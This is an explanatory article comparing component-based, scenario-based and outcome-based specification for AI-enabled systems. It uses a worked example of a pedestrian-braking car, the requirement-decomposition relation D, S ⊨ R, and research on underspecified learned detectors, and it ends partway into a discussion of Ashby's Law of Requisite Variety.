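# Outcome-based and scenario-based engineering as alternatives to component-based specification for AI-enabled systems

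## What are component-based, scenario-based and outcome-based specification?

A specification states what a system must do in enough detail that one group can build it and another can check the result. The usual approach is component-based specification, in which engineers start from the purpose of the whole system, work out what each part must contribute, and set requirements for each part's inputs and outputs. They expect that if the parts meet their requirements, the whole system will serve its purpose.

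Two other approaches address the whole system. In scenario-based specification, engineers describe a set of situations and state what the system must do in each. In outcome-based specification, they state which results the system must produce or avoid in the world, and how often, and leave the means to the builder. Both attract attention because of AI-enabled systems, in which at least one part has learned its behaviour from examples. Scenario methods are most developed in automated driving. People often judge AI software agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on a computer) by their results.

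### Basic terms

A system is a set of interacting parts with a common purpose, and a component is one of those parts, with a defined boundary, inputs and outputs. For example, a car's brake controller takes in a request to slow down and outputs a pressure command. A learned component gets its behaviour from training on data rather than from rules written by a programmer. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), a University of York method for arguing that such components are safe, counts both the trained model and the computer it runs on as the component. The computer matters when there is a time limit, because the same neural network runs more slowly on a slower chip.

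A system's context is the part of the world that it acts in and that affects the results of its actions. For a car, this includes the road surface, the weather and other people. A requirement is a condition that somebody wants to be true. Some requirements concern outputs, such as a brake command, which cross the system's boundary. Others concern outcomes, which are states or events in the world that the system helps bring about, such as a pedestrian reaching the far kerb unhurt.

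An operational design domain is the stated set of conditions under which a system is meant to work. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) defines a deliberately small one for SMIRK, an open-source demonstrator that brakes for pedestrians in a driving simulator. This domain covers single-lane asphalt roads in open country, clear weather with the sun overhead, speeds up to 70 km/h, no other traffic, and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h.

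Verification means checking that a system meets its specification. Validation means checking that a system that meets its specification gives users what they need. A product can pass verification and fail validation if the specification left something out. Car engineers sometimes use these terms differently. As Borg and colleagues describe the process in ISO 21448, a standard for hazards that arise without a malfunction in the car, developers use verification to deal with the hazardous scenarios they already know and validation to search for those they don't.

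### Requirement decomposition and the V-model

Requirement decomposition means dividing a requirement on a whole system into requirements on its components. Engineers draw the process as a V. At the top left, they find out what stakeholders, the people who will use, pay for or live with the system, need. *The 6-Ds of Creating AI-Enabled Systems* (2022) keeps that starting point for systems with AI in them. The engineers then derive system requirements from the need and allocate them to subsystems and components, where specialists take over. Design and construction sit at the bottom of the V. Going up the right side, the specialists test each component against its own requirements, join components into subsystems and test those, test the complete system, and then put it in front of the people who stated the need. Each level on the right checks the level opposite it on the left. In *Core and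 Periphery as Closed-System Precepts for Engineering General Intelligence*, Cody, Shadab and colleagues (2022) doubt that this scheme suits AI. They describe its assumption as roughly that the whole will work if the parts and the interfaces between them work.

SMIRK illustrates how a system requirement is broken down into component requirements. The system requirement is that the car shall brake automatically if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. Borg and colleagues derive two hazards from "if and only if". The car might miss a pedestrian, or it might brake for nothing, which they call ghost braking and rate as potentially fatal because the driver has no chance to counteract it. To address the first hazard, the pedestrian recognition component must identify pedestrians in all valid scenarios once the radar estimates a time to collision below four seconds. To address ghost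 braking, it must also reject false inputs that do not resemble its training data.

The next requirements are numerical. Within 80 m, the component must identify pedestrians with 93% accuracy and place them within 50 cm of their true position. Within 50 m, it may miss no more than 7% of pedestrians. It must process at least ten images a second. Some of these figures clearly relate to the task. At 70 km/h, the domain's top speed, a car covers 78 m in four seconds, which fits the 80 m range. The 93% figure is less closely tied to the task. Borg and colleagues took it from an example in the York guidance and then checked by experiment that it was adequate in their simulator. At a lower level still, the specification sets requirements on the training data. For instance, the box drawn around a pedestrian in an image must be no more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that holds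 the whole person.

### Domain assumptions, specification and requirement

The computer scientists Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson worked out a general answer to what makes such a division correct in the 1990s, and Zave names their 1997 paper *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering* as the mature form of it. In *The meaning of requirements*, Jackson (1997) separates the machine that engineers will build from the environment it will go into. A requirement, R, is something the customer wants to be true of the environment. In his example of a lift, the customer wants the lift car to come to the floor where somebody pressed the button. But the control computer can only switch a motor and read sensors. A specification, S, is a condition on only these events, which the machine and the environment share.

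Facts about the environment fill the gap between the switch and the moving car. If the motor is on and set to "up", the car starts to rise within 0.2 seconds; if the motor then goes off, the car halts after a further 8 inches. Such facts hold whatever the computer does. They are the domain assumptions, D (Jackson's own letter for them is E). The specification is good enough when

D, S ⊨ R

which means that R follows from D and S together, with no further knowledge of the environment. Put a machine that satisfies S into a world where D is true, and R will be true as well.

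So if D is false, a machine can satisfy S perfectly while R fails. *Gathering Requirements*, a textbook chapter on software with learned parts, illustrates this with Lufthansa flight 2904, which overran the runway at Warsaw in 1993. Pilots should be able to reverse the engines' thrust on the ground but never in the air. The software could not directly detect whether the plane was in the air, so it blocked reverse thrust unless it sensed at least 6.3 tons of weight on each landing gear or wheels turning faster than 72 knots. The runway was wet that day and the wind was strong. The wheels aquaplaned, one landing gear carried too little weight, and the software kept blocking reverse thrust for several seconds after touchdown, exactly as specified.

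Decomposition applies this same relation repeatedly. Van Lamsweerde's *From Worlds to Machines* gives the example of an automatic handbrake that should release when, and only when, the driver wants to start. Engineers replace "the driver wants to start" with "the driver is pressing the accelerator", then with "the engine speed is rising", and finally with a sensor value that software can read. Each replacement relies on an assumption about the world. The second assumption fails on a hot day, because switching on the air conditioning also raises the engine speed. The brake then releases when the driver doesn't want to start, even though every component has met its requirement.

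The three kinds of specification apply to different terms of the relation. A component-based specification divides S into S₁, S₂, S₃ and so on, one for each component, and makes each builder responsible for one of them. The people who divide S use D and R to guide them, and testers use R again in the system test, but a supplier working between those stages may never see D or R.

An outcome belongs to R. A specification is outcome-based when the buyer or regulator holds the builder to R itself, usually with a rate attached, and does not prescribe S. Having an R is not enough, because every component-based project has one too.

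Scenarios connect the two. A scenario specifies one case of D, such as a particular street, child and light, and what R requires in that case, so that engineers can test S on it. In *From Failure to Alignment*, Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) write such a case as D(θ), where θ represents settings like the pedestrian's size or the fog's density. They count a collision as a system failure only if the system was supposed to handle θ. In their simulated braking car, failing to detect a child in 50% fog counts as a system failure, while problems in extreme fog mean that they defined the operational design domain too loosely.

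### A car that brakes for pedestrians

The arithmetic of braking makes the difference concrete. Take a car at 50 km/h, or 13.9 m/s, that must stop before it reaches a pedestrian. Between the moment the pedestrian comes into view and the moment the brakes bite, the car carries on at full speed. With a total delay of 0.6 s it covers 13.9 × 0.6, or about 8.3 m. Then it brakes. At a steady 8 m/s² the distance is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration: 13.9² / 16, or about 12.1 m. The sum is 20.4 m, and a car with these figures cannot stop for anyone who appears closer than that. (The numbers are illustrative, and real brakes build up force gradually.)

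To turn this into component requirements, an engineer adds a margin, for example by raising the detection distance to 25 m, and divides the 0.6 s among the components.

| Component | Delay allowed | What else it must do |
|---|---|---|
| Camera and learned detector | 0.3 s | Report any pedestrian in the car's path, or about to enter it, from 25 m away |
| Decision software | 0.1 s | Request full braking if the car would hit the pedestrian, and otherwise not |
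| Brakes | 0.2 s | Slow the car by 8 m/s² on dry asphalt |

These are S₁, S₂ and S₃. They guarantee a stop only in combination with D. Braking at 8 m/s² requires a friction coefficient of at least 0.82 between tyre and road, and no component supplier controls the road. On a wet surface that allows only 5 m/s², the braking distance grows to 19.3 m and the total stopping distance to 27.6 m. A car that first had the pedestrian in view at 25 m would therefore reach the pedestrian at about 18 km/h, even though all three components had met their requirements. The result is also sensitive to the assumed speed, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. At 60 km/h, the total stopping distance on a dry road is already 27.4 m.

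Engineers choose each component's share. A car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 m in a tenth of a second, and a faster brake would leave time for the detector to make another attempt. Hawkins and colleagues add that where a conventional component, such as a radar, provides redundancy, engineers may set less demanding requirements for the learned component.

With a margin of 4.6 m, the detector's requirements have to limit consecutive misses, which good average accuracy does not rule out. If the camera takes ten images a second, a detector that misses the child in three consecutive images uses up 4.2 m, and a fourth miss means a collision. SMIRK therefore also requires that, in 99% of five-image sequences, the component misses a pedestrian in no more than one image.

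A better score on a component does not necessarily make the car safer. Bennaceur and colleagues replaced the detector in their simulated car with a larger one, which raised a standard accuracy measure from 0.47 to 0.55 and the computing time per image from 5.62 to 7.22 milliseconds. With the larger detector, the car braked late at short distances and still violated its safety requirement, which they attribute to the added computing time. Their explanation looks incomplete, because a car at 50 km/h moves only about 2 cm in the extra 1.6 milliseconds. Something else between the camera and the brake must also have added delay.

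### The same function as a scenario and as an outcome

An engineer can use a scenario to specify how a car must behave without mentioning detectors. For example, on a street with a 50 km/h limit, in daylight and on dry asphalt, a child steps out from behind a parked van 25 m ahead of the car and crosses at walking pace. The car must stop without touching the child. Engineers can check whether it does on a test track, using a dummy in place of the child.

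The wording of a scenario affects how much freedom the builder has. If the scenario specifies "a street with a 50 km/h limit", the builder could make the car slow to 40 km/h beside parked vans. At that speed, the car needs only 7.7 m to brake and could take 1.5 seconds to react and still stop in time. Specifying "a car travelling at 50 km/h" instead would rule out that solution.

US law contains a real requirement of this type. Under *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, a car must warn the driver and brake by itself to avoid hitting a pedestrian mannequin in a series of track tests. The tests take place between 0 and 40 °C, without rain or fog, in daylight of at least 2,000 lux or darkness of at most 0.2 lux, on a dry surface with a peak friction coefficient of 1.02. That is ample grip for the 8 m/s² assumed above, but a car could pass every test without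 anyone knowing how it brakes in the wet. In one test, an obstructed pedestrian crosses the road, much like the child behind the van. *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), an amendment by the US road safety agency NHTSA, corrected an error in that scenario, which shows that scenarios need checking like any other specification. The standard is due to apply from September 2029, though Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026) report in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* that litigation and a regulatory freeze have put its date and form in doubt.

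An outcome-based version could require that the car hit at most one pedestrian per 10 million kilometres (an invented rate) across all driving on urban streets with limits up to 50 km/h, in every kind of weather within the operational design domain. This version no longer mentions the van or the dry road. It covers every way of hitting a pedestrian, including those nobody thought of, and the builder may meet it with better brakes, lower speeds or routes that avoid school gates.

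That freedom can be useful. Bennaceur and colleagues also tried changing only the brake controller, so that the car braked gently once the detector was 30% confident of a pedestrian and fully above 85%. Collisions with children fell from every run to 2 runs in 25. This is one small simulated experiment, but an engineer given only the detector's requirement would have had no reason to consider changing the brake controller.

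An outcome-based specification that limits how often a car hits people also needs outcomes for completed journeys and needless braking, because a car that never left the garage would meet the limit. A target rate also gives engineers little guidance on what to build. Van Lamsweerde finds that requirements of the form "in at least X% of the cases" make it much more complicated to derive a specification and to argue that it suffices, with few methods to help.

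### What decomposition buys

Despite how much can go wrong between S and R, engineers divide systems partly so that people can work at the same time without knowing the details of each other's work. Jackson points out that a specification at the machine's boundary lets one group reason about lifts and passengers while another reasons about code. *Functional requirements decomposition in set-based design* (2022) proves a stronger statement and illustrates it on a cruise control system. If the sub-requirements are composable and refine the requirement above them (roughly, if they fit together and jointly guarantee it), teams at several levels can keep dividing their own requirements independently, and the finished system will still satisfy the one at the top. This guarantee depends on both conditions, and the second can fail. In the braking example, the table refines the requirement on a dry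 road but not on a wet one.

A second reason is that a system's parts may come from different suppliers, as when a carmaker buys its cameras from one firm and its brakes from another. Neither firm can sensibly promise a collision rate, which depends on the other's product and on the road, but each can promise how many tenths of a second its own product will take. Machine Learning in Production's *Gathering Requirements*, a 2023 Carnegie Mellon lecture by Eunsuk Kang and Christian Kästner, mentions that requirements can form the basis of a contract when a company outsources work and may later have to assign blame.

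Component requirements also help engineers locate faults. When the car hits the dummy behind the van, they can compare the recorded delays with the table and find, for example, that the detector took 0.5 s instead of the allowed 0.3 s. A count of collisions would not show this. Engineers can also reuse a brake that met its requirement in one model without starting from scratch, unless the new car is so heavy that the old tests no longer apply. Cody and colleagues want new principles for AI, but they acknowledge that the traditional ones are widely applied and largely successful.

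### Combinations, and other meanings of "outcome"

Engineers can combine these approaches. SMIRK has a requirement on the whole car and numerical requirements on the learned component, whose data comes from simulated scenarios. Borg and colleagues took images from 616 scenarios for each of eight simulated figures, mainly varying the figure's speed, angle of movement and distance from the car. A carmaker could set itself a maximum collision rate, use scenarios to decide whether a new version may go on the road, and use component requirements to buy parts. The approaches conflict only when their results differ, for example when every component passes but the collision rate is still too high, and somebody then has to decide which result counts.

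The word "outcome" is used in several senses. For Cody and colleagues, an outcome is a mathematical value determined by the environment's input to the system and the system's output, like an entry in a payoff table in game theory. *Requirements Engineering Challenges in Building AI-Based Complex Systems* (2019) cites a 2018 workshop paper whose title lists "Requirement, Outcome/data, and AI Driven Development", with outcomes separate from requirements. In Zave and Jackson's terms, an outcome is a requirement in the strictest sense. People who grade software agents may mean only that they check the end state of a task and ignore the steps. The American braking standard combines the outcome-based and scenario-based approaches, because it requires a result, "no contact with the mannequin", but only in listed scenarios on a test track.

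In the strict sense, an outcome-based specification concerns a result in the world outside the system and lets the builder choose how to achieve it. Even a demanding target for detector accuracy does not qualify, because a detection is an output of the system.

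## Why are learned components hard to specify on their own?

The brakes and the learned detector each have one line in the table for the braking car. The brake supplier can check its requirement with a stopwatch and an instrument that measures deceleration. The detector must report any pedestrian in the car's path from 25 m away, but nobody can write out in full what this requirement covers, and a detector that scores well on it in tests may still leave the car unable to stop.

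### No complete definition of "pedestrian"

The sentence "return the same items in ascending order" specifies the correct output of a sorting program for every list it might receive. Recognising a pedestrian in an image has no comparable specification. *Evaluation Metrics of Object Detection for Quantitative System-Level Analysis* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2023) illustrates the problem with handwritten digits, which people read easily even though nobody can practically state which arrangements of pixels count as a 3.

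To build a pedestrian detector, engineers collect images, ask people to draw a box around each pedestrian, and train a network to reproduce the boxes. *Software Engineering for AI-Based Systems* (Martínez-Fernández, Bogner and colleagues, 2021), a survey of 248 studies, lists this reliance on training data among the main differences from traditional software.

Labelled data serve as part of a learned component's specification. Whether a person on a scooter or a child in a pushchair counts as a pedestrian depends in practice on how the annotators labelled them. Badithela and colleagues had to make a similar choice when they took a detector trained on one collection of images and tested it on another. They counted everything labelled "human" in the second collection as a pedestrian. A team that defined pedestrians differently could have given the same detector a different score.

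Examples also make a weaker specification than a written rule, because a rule applies even to cases its author never imagined. A set of images covers only the cases in it, and nobody chose how the network extrapolates to the rest. SMIRK's limit on box size makes the labels more consistent, but it does not define who counts as a pedestrian.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

If the buyer gives up on a definition and asks only for a certain score on a set of test images, many different networks can meet the requirement, and chance largely decides which one the buyer gets. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified when it could return any of many models that score about equally on data like the training data.

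One of their experiments isolates the effect of chance in training, which starts from random numbers set by a value called the seed. The team trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the same photographs and changed only the seed. On ordinary test photographs, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. Copies two standard deviations above and below that average would score about 24.5% and 15%. A copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs did not reliably predict its accuracy on pixelated ones. Some changes to the photographs caused much less divergence. When the team altered the brightness, the standard deviation was only 0.3 points.

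This differs from the familiar problem of misleading training data. If doctors have drawn ink marks around the skin lesions they suspect, training pushes every copy to rely on the ink, and all of them will fail in the same way on unmarked skin. In the seed experiment, the copies had the same training data but failed to different degrees.

D'Amour and colleagues also examined medical models meant for real clinics. Ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease varied more on images from a camera type missing from their training data than on the standard test set. Only 287 images came from that camera type, but sampling noise would not easily explain the difference. A similar check on skin conditions gave weaker evidence, because noise could explain the variation in three of the four skin-type groups tested.

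Newer work finds the same sensitivity in language models. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that the benchmark accuracy of 1.3-billion-parameter models differs greatly from seed to seed, even when they all read the training text in the same order, though a standard measure of how well they predict text stays fairly stable. Scale may help, since *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that larger models trained from different seeds become more alike again late in training, while smaller ones never do. But the models agreed less reliably on infrequent words than on frequent ones, and infrequent cases tend to matter most in safety work.

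Variation between seeds also makes suppliers harder to compare. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) shows by simulation that this variation increases the evidence needed to call one medical-imaging model better than another.

A buyer can respond by adding tests with fog, blur or unfamiliar cameras. D'Amour and colleagues recommend such explicit tests, and their results suggest that a model can pass them without losing accuracy on ordinary inputs. Each added test rules out some unwanted models, but it covers only a condition that somebody thought to include.

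### Changing one part changes the others

Even a well-tested model can go wrong when something around it changes. A learned model mixes its inputs, so a change in one input can alter how the model should use all the others. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), Sculley and colleagues at Google summarized this as "changing anything changes everything" and called it entanglement.

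Suppose a learned component estimates a pedestrian's distance from two sensors, and sensor A has a fault that makes it read 2 m short. During training, the component learns to average the two readings and add 1 m, which gives the right answer. The supplier of sensor A then repairs the fault. Sensor A now meets its requirement better, and the learned component has not changed, but every estimate is 1 m too long. This error uses up more than a fifth of the 4.6 m margin in the braking example.

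Ordinary software can also contain a hidden correction, but a programmer wrote it on a line that another programmer can find. In a neural network, the correction is spread across many unlabeled weights that each contribute a little. Engineers can retrain the component after the repair, but the new model may behave differently in unusual conditions, and the software that uses its output has to handle a new pattern of errors.

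Sculley and colleagues also describe systems in which several models contribute to one answer. Improving one model can make the combined answer worse if its remaining errors coincide more often with those of the others. Teams then find it harder to work separately, because the pattern of one component's errors matters to the other components. Component requirements usually limit how many errors occur, not when they occur. The problem tends to appear after delivery, during maintenance, a stage that Martínez-Fernández and colleagues found researchers had neglected.

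### When misses come together

The timing of errors matters within a single detector as well. Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 1% of frames (single camera images), and the car can brake in time if the detector succeeds in at least one of ten frames. If the misses are independent of each other, the chance of missing all ten is 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰, which is effectively never. If the detector instead detects a given pedestrian either in all ten frames or in none, the chance is one in a hundred, even though its per-frame score is still 99%.

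Real detectors probably lie between these extremes. Suppose the detector always misses 0.1% of pedestrians, perhaps because of unusual clothing, and misses the others at random often enough to bring its overall miss rate to 1%.

| How the misses are distributed | Frames missed | Chance of missing all ten frames |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 1% | 10⁻²⁰ |
| 0.1% of pedestrians always missed, other misses independent | 1% | about 10⁻³ |
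| All ten frames missed or none | 1% | 10⁻² |

In the middle row, random misses contribute almost nothing to braking failures, so the car fails to brake about as often as it meets a pedestrian it cannot detect. A per-frame score does not show this, because only a tenth of the missed frames come from those pedestrians.

Misses in neighbouring frames are likely to be related, since the same coat or glare usually appears in all of them. The same problem affects the statistics in *MOVER* (2026), a paper on learned driving. Among 15,357 checks on recorded drives, one version of the planner produced 29 planned positions that would mean a collision, and another produced 18. Even a test that treats the checks as independent finds this difference inconclusive (p = 0.14), and the paper notes that the evidence is weaker than the test suggests because consecutive observations share a scene.

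A component requirement can allow for related misses if it counts encounters instead of frames. *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* (2025) contains requirements of this form for an aircraft perception system with learned parts. One demands a probability above 0.9999 that the detector notices an intrusion on the runway before the separation becomes unsafe. (The English sentence for this requirement has "0.99%" and only the structured version has 0.9999, so the figure needs as much checking as the detector.)

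SMIRK's rule about five-image sequences works in a similar way, and it is stricter than it looks. If a detector missed pedestrians at random in 7% of single images, the most SMIRK allows, it would miss a pedestrian at least twice in about 4% of five-image sequences, but the rule allows that in only 1%. The disadvantage of counting sequences or encounters is that several images produce only one test result.

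### From a confusion matrix to the chance of stopping

Engineers can also calculate how a detector's errors affect the whole system. *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2021) starts from a confusion matrix, a table of how often the detector reports each label for each true kind of object. In the paper's example, when a pedestrian is at the roadside, the detector reports a pedestrian with probability 10/15, another object with probability 2/15 and nothing with probability 3/15.

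The car moves along a row of 65 cells, and the pedestrian may be beside cell 57. The car must stop in cell 56 if the pedestrian is there, must not stop in that cell otherwise, and must never stop earlier. At each step the car acts on the latest label. "Pedestrian" makes it follow a plan that ends in cell 56, "other object" makes it slow to one cell per step, and "nothing" makes it speed up. For every combination of position and speed, the method works out the move each label would cause and assigns that move the label's probability. This produces a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of each next state depends only on the present state. A program then adds up the probabilities of all the paths that meet the requirement.

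One case is simple enough to check by hand. A car that starts at the top speed of 10 has to slow down at every step if it is to stop in time. In each of the first nine steps it needs the label "pedestrian" or "other object", which has probability 12/15, and in the last step it needs "pedestrian":

(12/15)⁹ × 10/15 ≈ 0.089

So with a detector that recognises a pedestrian two times in three, the car stops correctly about one time in eleven. (The paper prints the result as 0.895, apparently because of a misplaced decimal point.)

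The multiplication assumes that errors at different steps are independent. If the detector instead gave the same label at every step, the car would stop correctly whenever that label was "pedestrian", which has a probability of 0.67. Related errors help this car, although they made failure far more likely in the ten-frame example, because this controller needs an unbroken run of suitable labels while the other needs only one detection. *Evaluation Metrics for Object Detection for Autonomous Systems* (2022), by the same three researchers, concludes that the choice of a good detector depends on the planning and control software that will use it.

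How a detector should perform also depends on which requirement on the car matters more. A detector that reports pedestrians more readily makes the car more likely to stop for a real pedestrian, but also more likely to stop when no one is there. Badithela and colleagues found that maximising either precision or recall, the two usual detector scores, could not satisfy all the requirements on the car.

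In 2023 Badithela and colleagues applied the method to YOLOv3, an older detector, and to images from real streets. Within 10 m, the detector found only 31 of 152 pedestrians, or 20%. They also counted whole images, because a car that will stop for anyone needs to know only whether somebody is there. The detector reported a pedestrian in 22 of the 81 images that had pedestrians and no other objects in that range, or 27%. Measuring errors separately for each distance roughly doubled the calculated chance of meeting the requirement at low speeds, but the chance was still only about 20% when the car's maximum speed was one cell per step. With hypothetical detectors that recognised more than 99% of pedestrians, it came close to 100%.

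These percentages can't be used to judge current cars, because the detector was trained on a different collection of images and used one camera, the pedestrians in the model stood still, and the calculation left out tracking, which combines detections over time. The method also needs a description of the controller, which a detector's supplier may not have. The team suggests that the designers of the whole system could choose how to measure the detector, and its builders could then develop and test it on their own.

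A single average would be a poor measure of a learned component because both its error rate and the harm its errors cause depend on the situation. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) applies a confusion matrix to a network that guides aircraft along taxiways. The network placed the aircraft in the correct one of five positions across the taxiway for 62% of 11,108 images. It was right 84% of the time when the aircraft was near the centre line, but only 25% and 36% of the time at the two outermost positions, where a correction is most urgent. Using a mathematical model, *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) finds that, at high speed, perception failures of the same probability do more harm on open roads than at intersections. At low speed, they do more harm at intersections.

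### How well component scores predict driving

Component scores can still be informative. Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023), in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, trained eight types of detector and saved each one halfway through training and at the end. They then drove a simulated car with each of the 16 versions, keeping the rest of the software the same. Average precision, the usual detector score, correlated at 0.81 with the overall driving score and 0.90 with the number of collisions (both as absolute values). A variant that gives more weight to nearby objects reached 0.955 for collisions. Testing a detector on recorded data took about four minutes, while a full set of simulated drives took three days.

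This is good evidence that a much better detector usually makes for a better car. It is weaker evidence for choosing between two good detectors, because including half-trained versions widens the range of quality, which tends to raise correlations. Schreier and colleagues recommend the scores for rough comparisons. They also used only one planner, so the ranking might change with a different one.

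The evidence is less favourable for networks that turn camera images directly into a driving plan. Researchers often score these networks by how closely they match what a driver did in a recording. Codevilla, López and colleagues found in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018) that two models with identical prediction error could drive very differently. Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar tested more towns and harder manoeuvres in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) and found an even weaker link between prediction error and driving performance. They point out that recordings contain few emergencies, and that an error of a given size may be harmless in one direction and cause a collision in the other. Small errors can also build up once the car acts on its own plan.

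A better measure can restore much of the link. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compares eight driving methods. The distance between planned and recorded paths had no clear relation to driving quality (a rank correlation of −0.36, p = 0.43), although eight methods are too few to rule out a moderate one. A score that also includes safety and progress had a correlation of 0.90. *EPSM* (2025) proposes a similar measure for detectors, which weights errors by how critical they are and how severe an accident could be, but notes that it cannot guarantee a safe vehicle. To choose such weights, engineers need to know about speeds, roads and brakes, so in Zave and Jackson's terms they have to bring D and R back into the component's requirement.

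### What reviews of the field report

*How Mature is Requirements Engineering for AI-based Systems?* (Umm-e-Habiba, Haug and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 126 studies published up to July 2023. The most common challenges included specifying requirements, explaining what a system does, and the gap between machine learning engineers and end users. The review also reports that data scientists now specify high-level requirements, and that the resulting systems may put data quality ahead of what stakeholders asked for.

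*Requirements Engineering for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Ahmad, Abdelrazek and colleagues, 2022), an earlier review of 43 studies, found that existing methods did not adapt well enough to AI. It mentions a process at Microsoft in which teams decide on requirements according to which features are feasible and which models suit the problem. This reverses the V-model, which starts with what stakeholders need.

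Evidence from practitioners is thinner. Martínez-Fernández and colleagues cite a review of neural networks in cars by Borg and others, who checked their findings in workshops and a survey of 49 practitioners. The review found a considerable gap between safety standards and the nature of learned systems. Reviews like these show what researchers write about, but they cannot show how often projects fail because of poor requirements. Of the 43 studies in the 2022 review, 13 had no empirical part.

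### Partial and human-referenced requirements

Some researchers still specify the component but accept that the specification will be incomplete. In *Improving ML Safety with Partial Specifications* (2019), Rick Salay and Krzysztof Czarnecki argue that engineers who cannot fully define a concept can still state part of what a correct component must do. As an illustration, a pedestrian is never ten metres tall, does not move 20 m in a tenth of a second, and is still a pedestrian in a mirror image. Engineers can use such facts to train and test the network.

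Partial specifications reduce underspecification because each fact excludes some models that score well. But a detector that never reported anybody would violate none of the three facts above, so engineers still need a performance requirement and must decide how to measure performance.

Hu and colleagues, in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (2022), use human eyesight as the reference. If a change to an image, such as added blur, does not affect people's decisions, it should not affect the network's either. The team ran experiments to measure how much change people tolerate, which gives a limit that a program can test against. Within that limit, engineers can require the network to stay as accurate as before, or to keep giving the same answer, which can be checked without labeling the images.

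This approach avoids the need to define a pedestrian. It also justifies the number in the requirement, unlike the 93% that SMIRK's developers took from an example. However, it covers only changes that engineers can simulate. A network that misses a pedestrian in a certain coat in a clear image can also make the same mistake in a blurred one. Human eyesight may also be too low a standard, because people see poorly in the dark and the American braking standard includes tests in almost complete darkness.

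Neither approach limits how a detector's misses cluster over ten frames or accounts for the car's speed and brakes. Even if a detector meets both kinds of requirement, engineers have to test it in a particular car, or in a model of that car, to find out whether it is good enough for that car.

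## What is the theoretical case for engineering by outcomes?

An engineer who knows a particular car's speed, brakes and software can still work out what its detector must do. Niloofar Shadab, Tyler Cody, Alejandro Salado and Peter Beling, systems engineers at Virginia Tech and the University of Arizona, doubt that this approach will work for more intelligent systems. They use systems theory, the study of what all kinds of systems have in common, to argue that engineers should start from outcomes. Shadab's doctoral dissertation, *Closed System Precepts in Systems Engineering for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), brings together four of their papers.

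### Open and closed systems

Engineers who follow the V-model treat every component as an open system, which takes inputs from its surroundings and returns outputs. Cody and colleagues object that an AI system often changes the surroundings that supply its inputs. When a warehouse robot moves a shelf, for example, it changes what its camera will see next.

They treat intelligence as a property of the relation between a system and its environment. On that view, the same machine could act intelligently in one warehouse and foolishly in another, and correct input-output behaviour would not reliably lead to the outcome people want. If intelligence were a property of the system alone, they reason, engineers could go on dividing systems into components as before.

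*Exploring Core and Periphery Precepts in Biological and Artificial Intelligence* (Shadab, Cody and colleagues, 2025) describes a gradual move from open to closed systems. Engineers begin with a system alone, then add the systems that supply its inputs and receive its outputs. The system learns how its outputs lead to its later inputs and begins to use this. Finally, the engineers draw the boundary around the system and everything it interacts with, so that nothing crosses it. Perhaps only the universe is strictly closed in this sense, but the paper treats closure as a simplification that can be useful, as it is in thermodynamics.

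Cody and colleagues argue that component requirements miss something, because functional specifications of deep neural networks are nearly the same across an enormous number of uses, while the outcomes people need from them vary greatly. This similarity holds for how a network passes numbers from layer to layer, but less so for the requirements that engineers write for a particular product. For example, SMIRK's limits on missed pedestrians within 50 m would make no sense for a network that examines skin lesions.

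Feedback alone doesn't prevent decomposition either. *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) by W. Ross Ashby, the source of much of the team's theory, discusses a water bath with a thermostat. The heater warms the water whose temperature the thermostat reads, so the device influences its own inputs. Engineers can still specify the sensor, switch and heater separately because they know how water responds to heat. Badithela and colleagues' model of a braking car also contained a feedback loop, since each movement affected where the car would be when the next label arrived. They could still calculate the chance of a correct stop from the detector's errors.

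The argument is stronger when the surroundings change in ways that engineers did not model. Suppose pedestrians learn that automated cars always brake, and start stepping out 15 m ahead of them instead of 25 m. The car in the earlier example needs 20.4 m to stop from 50 km/h, so it would now hit these pedestrians at about 33 km/h, even though every component still meets its requirement. The car's reliable braking has made D false in the relation D, S ⊨ R. The test with the child behind the van would no longer represent the street, but a limit on the collision rate would still apply, and a rising rate would alert engineers to the change. They could then revise D and divide the requirement again, so even this case is a reason to monitor outcomes but not to abandon component requirements.

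### The Law of Requisite Variety

The team's mathematics starts from Ashby's result about regulators, meaning anything that keeps a quantity where somebody wants it despite disturbances. He presents regulation as a game played on a table of outcomes. One player picks a row, which stands for a disturbance. The regulator sees the choice and picks a column, which stands for a response. The outcome is in the cell where they meet.

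Variety is the number of different possibilities, usually on a logarithmic scale. With n equally likely possibilities it is log₂ n bits, and with unequal probabilities Cody and colleagues use Shannon entropy, −Σ p log₂ p. They write the Law of Requisite Variety as

minimum outcome variety = max(environment variety − response variety, 0)

The weather could leave an unheated room between 0 and 15 degrees too cold, in whole degrees, with each value equally likely. These 16 possible disturbances amount to 4 bits. The heater has four settings, or 2 bits, and can add 0, 4, 8 or 12 degrees.

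| Room too cold by | Heater adds | Room still too cold by |
|---|---|---|
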